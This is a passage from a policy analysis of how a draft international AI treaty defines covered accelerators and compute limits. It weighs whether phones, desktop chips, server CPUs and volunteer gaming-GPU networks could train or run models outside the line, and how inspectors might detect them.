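Three M3 Ultra computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each have 1,536 gigabytes in total, so a small video studio could break the rule by accident, depending on what "accelerator memory" means. The draft doesn't define the term. Because the M3 Ultra's processors share their memory, a literal reader could count all of it. But the article that sets out the monitoring duty describes the limit simply as "capacity", and an appendix on finding hidden chips mentions only computing capacity, so the text also supports a reading in which the studio complies.

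The reasons for the limit favour not applying it to the studio. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to stop people from splitting a banned training run among many small groups of chips. Together, the three computers have less than a third of one H100's TPP. At half their peak speed, their GPUs would need about seven years to perform even 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues also say they want to spare hobbyists. Eleven DGX Sparks, the small desktop computers that contain GB10, would also exceed the memory limit. At launch prices, they cost about $44,000, less than a tenth of the price of 16 H100s.

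An annex could fix this by counting only HBM, but that part of the test would then not cover accelerators with cheaper memory. It could also ignore the memory of any group with less than, say, one H100-equivalent of computing capacity. That would exempt the three M3 Ultras but not the eleven DGX Sparks, which together have about 1.4 H100-equivalents.

The computing limit has a different side effect, which is that it covers groups of chips that nobody uses for AI. Under the notes, it applies to any chips that people could configure to train or run AI. A company with a few dozen large Xeons in one building would have to declare them, even if the chips only ran databases. The drafters accept this to some extent. They list "every supercomputer" as an example, which would include LineShine, the Chinese machine without GPUs. They also expect some military and intelligence data centres to exceed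 the limit without doing any AI work, and offer those centres less intrusive inspections.

### Applying the definition at a foundry

The capacity limit cannot be used to single out AI chips at the factory, because it applies to groups of chips and any wafer holds a large group. A wafer has room for roughly 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres. Their NPUs have a combined TPP of about 340,000, or 21 H100-equivalents, so a single wafer of phone chips would exceed the limit. At this stage the treaty has to rely on the definition of an AI chip instead.

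The draft requires inspectors to track every new AI chip from fabrication until someone installs it in a declared facility. If phone processors counted as AI chips, every new phone would have to go into a monitored data centre. Otherwise, makers could sell the processors freely within the countries that join, but would still need permission to sell them to other countries, because the draft controls exports of all chips made at 28 nanometres or below, whatever their purpose.

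Scher and colleagues say that phone chips come from some of the same processes as AI chips but are "easily differentiated", because current AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Only the HBM would help inspectors distinguish them, since all the test chips have matrix engines, and inspectors couldn't check for HBM until the packaging stage. Elsewhere in the same commentary, the drafters say that a chip's function is hard to judge from its outward characteristics, which seems more accurate.

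It isn't clear who would make the judgement. Even a foundry with the right to analyse a chip's design file couldn't tell from it which of the chip's uses matters most. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose random factory inspections to look for unregistered AI-relevant chips. Inspectors would first need to know that the chip on the production line matches the paperwork. Baker and colleagues say that a method for matching a scanned chip to its design description still needs research. According to Harack and colleagues, techniques that might check the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it, so inspectors could use them only on samples.

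In practice, the designer would declare the chip's purpose, and inspectors would look for signs that the declaration was false, such as HBM in a supposed phone chip. A purpose test at the foundry would therefore mostly test the designer's honesty, as the American system of approved designers does.

### Lists, annexes and a standing body

A treaty could avoid the question of purpose by naming the chips it covers. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships each country had to scrap. That worked for battleships, which were few, easy to see and slow to build. A list of accelerators would also be short, and a foundry could apply it without judging anyone's intentions. The list should name die designs instead of products, because the H100 and the H20 share a die.

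A list of chips leaves open how to treat a design that isn't on it. Exempting unlisted chips would let a company make a new accelerator in quantity before anyone adds it, while covering them would make every new phone and television chip wait for clearance. The online proposal *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* favours starting with a broad register, because it is easier to remove a chip later than to trace chips already sold.

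An annex with a technical threshold would cover new designs automatically, but the threshold would need regular revision. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years, and its authors say the interval may have to be shorter. A desktop chip whose speed doubles every two years would be 2.8 times as fast by the first review.

The draft's research rules make this worse. They restrict work on faster or more efficient AI chips, while ordinary processors could go on improving, so the treaty itself would shrink the gap between the two groups. The drafters suggest that the restrictions might later extend to consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently, which would bring phone and desktop processors under the treaty.

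A standing technical body could react faster. Under the draft, it would propose changes to definitions, and the United States and China could each veto them. Its director could make some urgent changes for 30 days without waiting for approval, including changes to the size of a covered group of chips but not to the definition of an AI chip.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. In 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of most tightly controlled chemicals, 20 months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020. That is quick for a treaty, but Nvidia can release a new generation of chips in about the same time. The United States needed only a year to close the gap in its export rules that had allowed the A800 and H800, because it could act alone.

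When both governments have a veto, whether new designs are covered by default matters more than how fast the procedure is. If new designs are exempt until both governments agree to list them, either one can protect its own company's new accelerator by refusing. If they are covered until both agree to exempt them, the government that wants the exemption has to supply the evidence. Covering new designs by default is safer, but it lets each government hold up the other's phone industry.

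Aarne and Petrie expect the thresholds to need continuous renegotiation, since no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own foundries from ignoring them. They are still optimistic that workable thresholds can be found, and point to the US export rules of 2023, after which smuggling largely replaced legal workarounds. This reading is a little generous, because Nvidia designed the H20 to fit those same rules. More usefully, they suggest setting a low threshold for registering data-centre chips and deciding later which need closer oversight. Registration is a small burden, so including some Xeons by mistake would do far less harm than moving them all into monitored buildings.

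## Whether computing power outside the line matters

A regulator could accept a line that misses some chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Phones, laptops and CPUs are hard to combine in this way, so leaving them out should make little difference.

The largest models need many connected chips. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 405B, an open model from 2024, on 16,384 H100s (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, in *Agora*). According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips in such a run work through a batch of text, make a small change to the model's weights and share the change with one another, several times a second. It is less clear how much computing power ordinary chips have in total, and how much of it anyone could combine.

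### How much computing power ships each year

Computing power is easier to total for accelerators than for the chips outside the line. *AI Chip Sales*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its dense peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's. By this measure, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5 per cent of the total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The total was therefore about 4.5 million, or 18 million a year at that rate.

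Shipments have grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If shipments grew at the same rate, they would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips alone reached 2 million in the third quarter.

Ordinary chips are harder to count. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* leaves phones and PCs out of its estimate because using them together would probably be too difficult. The table below assumes round numbers for yearly shipments and a wide range for average speed:

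| | Shipped per year | Average peak at 8 bits, TOPS | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1 billion | 5 to 30 | 2.5 to 15 |
| PCs, including gaming cards | 250 million | 20 to 60 | 2.5 to 7.6 |
| Server CPUs | 25 million | 30 to 150 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| All ordinary chips | | | 5 to 25 |
| Data-centre accelerators | | | 18 to 40 |

The averages are guesses. A flagship phone's NPU reaches about 70 TOPS, but most phones are cheaper models. Many PCs have neither a fast NPU nor a gaming graphics card, and many server CPUs have no matrix engine.

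Ordinary chips would add between a seventh and three-fifths as much peak computing power as 40 million H100-equivalents of accelerators. That is too much to dismiss on size alone, though the ratio is probably falling. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years while accelerator shipments grow 3.3-fold a year, the ratio falls by more than half each year.

Peak speed also makes phones look much more useful than they are. In the fine-tuning tests described earlier, a phone performed about 1.2 trillion useful operations per second, and roughly half that when it had to pause to cool down. An H100 can perform about 790 trillion. Suppose a million owners of flagship phones let them train a model for eight hours a night while they charge. The phones would equal 35,000 H100s by peak speed, but they would do the work of about 270, even if they lost no time to communication.

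The same discount would reduce the computing power of a whole year's phones from millions of H100-equivalents to between 20,000 and 120,000, even if every owner took part. The phones would also use more electricity than the H100s they replaced. Matching one H100 would take about 660 running phones, which at an assumed 5 watts each would draw about 3.3 kilowatts, compared with about 1 kilowatt for the H100 and its share of the server.

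Server CPUs need a smaller discount because they run day and night and already have fast network connections. Gaming cards are even closer to accelerators.

### Matching 16 H100s

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and a combined memory bandwidth of 53.6 trillion bytes per second. The number of other chips needed to match them depends heavily on what one compares:

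| Chip | By operations | By memory capacity | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300A | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Grace Hopper | 16 | 14, or 3 with the CPU's memory | 14, or 12 with the CPU's memory |
| Xeon 6980P | 38 to 61 | 2, with a terabyte each | 64 |
| GB10 | About 130 | 10 | About 200 |
| M3 Ultra | About 170 | 3 | 66 |
| Phone with 16 gigabytes | About 450 | 80 | About 670 |

The phone's last figure assumes a bandwidth of 80 billion bytes per second.

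The three answers are within a factor of two of each other for the MI300A but differ more than fiftyfold for the M3 Ultra. Three M3 Ultras can hold any model that fits on 16 H100s, but they would take more than 50 times as long to train it. Epoch AI now publishes an index for comparing chips that run models, which covers memory and the links between chips as well as operations.

Price doesn't rule out ordinary chips as substitutes for H100s. Matching the operations of 16 H100s would take 127 DGX Sparks, which contain the GB10. At launch prices, the Sparks would cost about $508,000, close to the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for the H100s. Forty-eight RTX 4090 gaming cards would also match the H100s' operations, and would cost about $77,000 at the launch price of $1,599 each. The buyer would also need computers to put the cards in, and would have to get all 48 to work together without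 NVLink.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Slow links are the main obstacle to combining scattered machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second. After each batch, every machine would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for each of the model's 671 billion weights. This would take about 8 days, and training requires about 235,000 batches.

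Experiments with smaller models show the same problem. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) compared training an 800-million-weight model on long texts over a data-centre network and over links of 300 million bits per second. Without compression, training took more than 20 times as long over the slower links. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on single GPUs with home-grade connections, and found that ordinary training kept the GPUs busy only 1 per cent of the time.

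In DiLoCo, the best-known remedy, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the machines combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the machines send a five-hundredth as much data and the model is only slightly worse. The variant in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* raised the share of time the GPUs were busy to between 45 and 82 per cent.

DiLoCo works less well as more machines join. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight is equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much arithmetic as a run in one place.

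A million phones would do worse. Working at night, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins, in about 54 days if communication took no time. The same trend suggests they would need 15 times as much arithmetic to get the same result, which would take more than two years. Each phone would also have to hold a full copy of the model. The usual training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a phone with 16 gigabytes couldn't hold even a billion-weight model. Using 10²⁴ operations to train a model that small would take about 170 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

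Splitting the model among machines avoids the memory limit. In May and June 2026, the company Pluralis Research used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, mostly on consumer GPUs that volunteers connected over the internet. Avraham and colleagues describe how their system, Agora, works:

1. Pluralis divides the model's layers into seven stages. Each GPU holds one stage, and many GPUs hold copies of the same one.
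2. A program called a trainer, which doesn't need a GPU, sends a piece of text to a GPU with the first stage. That GPU runs its layers and the results go on to a GPU with the next stage.
3. The last stage measures the model's error, and the corrections travel back through the same GPUs.
4. Every 20 steps, GPUs with the same stage average 5 per cent of their weights in the background, so that their copies don't drift apart.

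The uncompressed results for one piece of text come to 671 million bits at each handover, which take several seconds to send over a home connection. Pluralis designed the model so that these results can be expressed in a hundredth as many numbers without losing information. With this compression, the typical GPU in the middle stages spent 276 milliseconds computing and 139 milliseconds communicating for each piece of text.

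The run lasted 40 days and covered 500 billion tokens. Volunteers contributed 330 machines, with about 60 connected at any time, and machines joined or left more than 1,200 times. Together, the GPUs had the peak speed of about 40 H100s, but they processed 63 per cent as many tokens as an H100 cluster with the same peak speed would have, so they did the work of roughly 25 H100s. The model learned almost as well as one trained with the same methods in a single cluster.

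Pluralis-8B is good evidence that gaming cards can train a useful model without a data-centre network, but much weaker evidence that phones and CPUs can. A contributor needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, a further 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 million bits per second, which would rule out any phone. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own machines, because those stages had to be reliable, and kept four of its own machines in each middle stage.

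The run took about 3 × 10²² operations, enough to need approval under the draft treaty. But a volunteer with one gaming card has far less computing power than the limit of 16 H100s, so inspectors would have had no reason to visit. The same network would need to be 32 times as large or run 32 times as long to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations.

A larger training run over the internet used hardware that any sensible line would cover. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Each had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit by both operations and memory. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes to the weights. The model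 scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size from 2023.

| Run | Weights | Hardware | Connection, million bits per second | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | Mostly single consumer GPUs | 703 download (median) | 63 per cent of an H100 cluster's |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Groups of at least eight B200s | 500 download, 110 upload | 94.5 per cent of the time spent computing |
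| *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) | 1.5 billion | Single GPUs | About 50 to 1,000 | 45 to 82 per cent of the time spent computing |

The first efficiency figure isn't comparable with the other two, because an ordinary cluster also runs well below its peak.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two cases that people often confuse: a company spreading its own training run over several data centres, and a community pooling its members' machines. The same methods help both. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), for example, reduces bandwidth needs enough for training to use spare capacity in distant regions. A line around accelerators would still cover the company's chips, wherever it put them, but would miss much of the community's hardware.

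In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest community training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train leading models, but that their computing power was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. It doesn't expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to find enough hardware.

The largest volunteer project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a training run would pass 10²⁴ operations in five days. But simulating proteins is a different kind of work from AI training, so the figure only shows how much hardware volunteers might offer. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the project's 280,000 GPUs provided about 94 per cent of its computing power and its 4.8 million CPUs the rest, which makes one GPU worth about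 270 CPUs. A count of this volunteer computing power could therefore leave out ordinary CPUs with little effect, but not consumer GPUs.

### Running finished models

Ordinary chips are much better at running models than at training them, partly because running a model across several machines requires them to exchange less data. When a model is split between two desktop computers, only the results for the current token have to cross the cable. For a model the size of Pluralis-8B, that is about 20 kilobytes, which a 10-gigabit connection carries in under 20 microseconds.

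Two M3 Ultra computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each could hold DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per weight. If each holds half the layers, they take turns working on each token. Each token requires reading about 37 gigabytes of weights, so at 819 gigabytes per second the pair could generate at most about 22 tokens per second for one user. A third computer would add memory but not speed. This is still a useful service from equipment that fits on a desk, and people already use smaller machines similarly. Futurum Group's *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* describes Apple's Mac mini as one of the first consumer devices that could act as a compact personal AI server.

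CSET is right in principle that CPUs can take over this work and free accelerators for training, but it takes a lot of CPUs. An H100 reads its memory about four times as fast as a Xeon 6980P and, in the tests described earlier, did about 20 times as much arithmetic as a chip of the same generation. To free 1,000 H100s, a cloud company would need roughly 4,000 large Xeons if memory speed was the limit and 20,000 if arithmetic was. A company that already owns idle Xeons might do this, but one that had to buy them would be paying for a lot of hardware to free a modest number of accelerators.

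Newer training methods blur the distinction between training a model and running it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, and the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights. The machines generating attempts could use a version of the model a few steps out of date, so slow connections mattered less.

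A treaty that exempted chips suited only to running models would therefore exempt chips that can do much of the work in this kind of training. This is a better reason to worry about desktop hybrids and large CPUs than the chance that someone will train a model on them from scratch.

### Whether anyone would notice

Scher and Thiergart accept that pooled gaming GPUs would be a major problem for an agreement, and point out that people have already pooled hardware to mine cryptocurrency. But they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to detect any large attempt. This is convincing for a project that relies on volunteers, because nobody could recruit a million phone owners in secret. Pluralis, for example, opened its run to anyone with suitable hardware, and a public website showed how many machines were taking part and roughly where they were.

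A government that bought the machines itself wouldn't need volunteers. It could put gaming cards or desktop computers in its own buildings, where only its staff would know about them. Inspectors would then have to find the buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten show how quickly this gets harder as the site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents at the site | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large water-cooled chiller plants or cooling towers, unusual for a building of that size |
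| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed the four smaller ones. Ordinary chips would take up more space than H100s for the same computing power, so a site full of them might be somewhat easier to spot.

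A government could also divide the work among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres, and argue that a state determined to cheat could easily afford to do so if it raised the cost by 30 per cent. At Pluralis's 63 per cent efficiency, a run needs about 59 per cent more computing power than it would in one cluster, which is a serious handicap for a company but probably not for such a state.

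The traffic between sites might reveal them. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data groups of chips exchange and with which addresses, although cloud providers would have to share that information. They also note that the machines in one run over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and that an operator could delay the exchanges further to hide the pattern.

### If dangerous AI needs fewer chips

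The case for an imperfect line depends on dangerous AI continuing to need thousands of accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that it will. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability, and better chips reduce the hardware needed to perform them. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect consumer GPUs and low-bandwidth training to make limits harder to enforce.

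Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²² in a little over three years. Pluralis has already done a training run of that size on a network of mostly volunteers' gaming cards. The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods to slow this trend, but Pluralis-8B relied on methods already published.

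More efficient training also helps those with the most chips, who can use the same improvements to train better models. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. An agreement that covers only the most capable models at any given time can therefore concentrate on large groups of accelerators for much longer. The draft treaty is instead meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, so ordinary chips matter more each year.

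The problem would be worst if small models became dangerous by themselves. People can already run them on laptops, so Scher and Thiergart warn that an agreement might then have to monitor laptops as well. A definition of an AI accelerator would then be little help.

### The cost of covering a billion phones

Covering phones would overwhelm the system meant to track accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million, while phone makers ship about 50 times as many phones every year. Even a test that classified 99.9 per cent of phones correctly would raise about a million false alarms a year. Monitoring what people do on their phones would also invade their privacy, which Scher and Thiergart count as a drawback of extending any agreement to consumer hardware.

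The benefit of covering phones would be small by comparison. If 1 per cent of a year's phones were used in a secret training run, and all of them were flagships, they would match about 2,700 H100s, before communication losses. The gaps in the records of accelerators are far larger. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing AI chips are unaccounted for, even after excluding those investigators could probably trace to an owner. Finding even 1 per cent of these chips would do more for an agreement than covering every phone.

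Whether to register server CPUs is harder to decide. Makers ship far fewer of them, mostly to companies that already keep records of their equipment, so registering the largest CPUs would be fairly cheap. The main gain would be knowing who could use CPUs to run AI models or to free up accelerators for other work.

Of the chips outside the line, gaming cards and desktop hybrids matter most, because they are cheap for the arithmetic or memory they provide, and volunteers have shown that gaming cards can train a model together. Monitoring every owner would be out of proportion to the risk, since one card or desktop computer can do little by itself. Recording large orders would be more practical. A household has no use for 48 RTX 4090s or 127 DGX Sparks, and a seller can see the size of an order without knowing the buyer's plans. A government determined to cheat could still split its orders among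 front companies, as buyers of accelerators already do.
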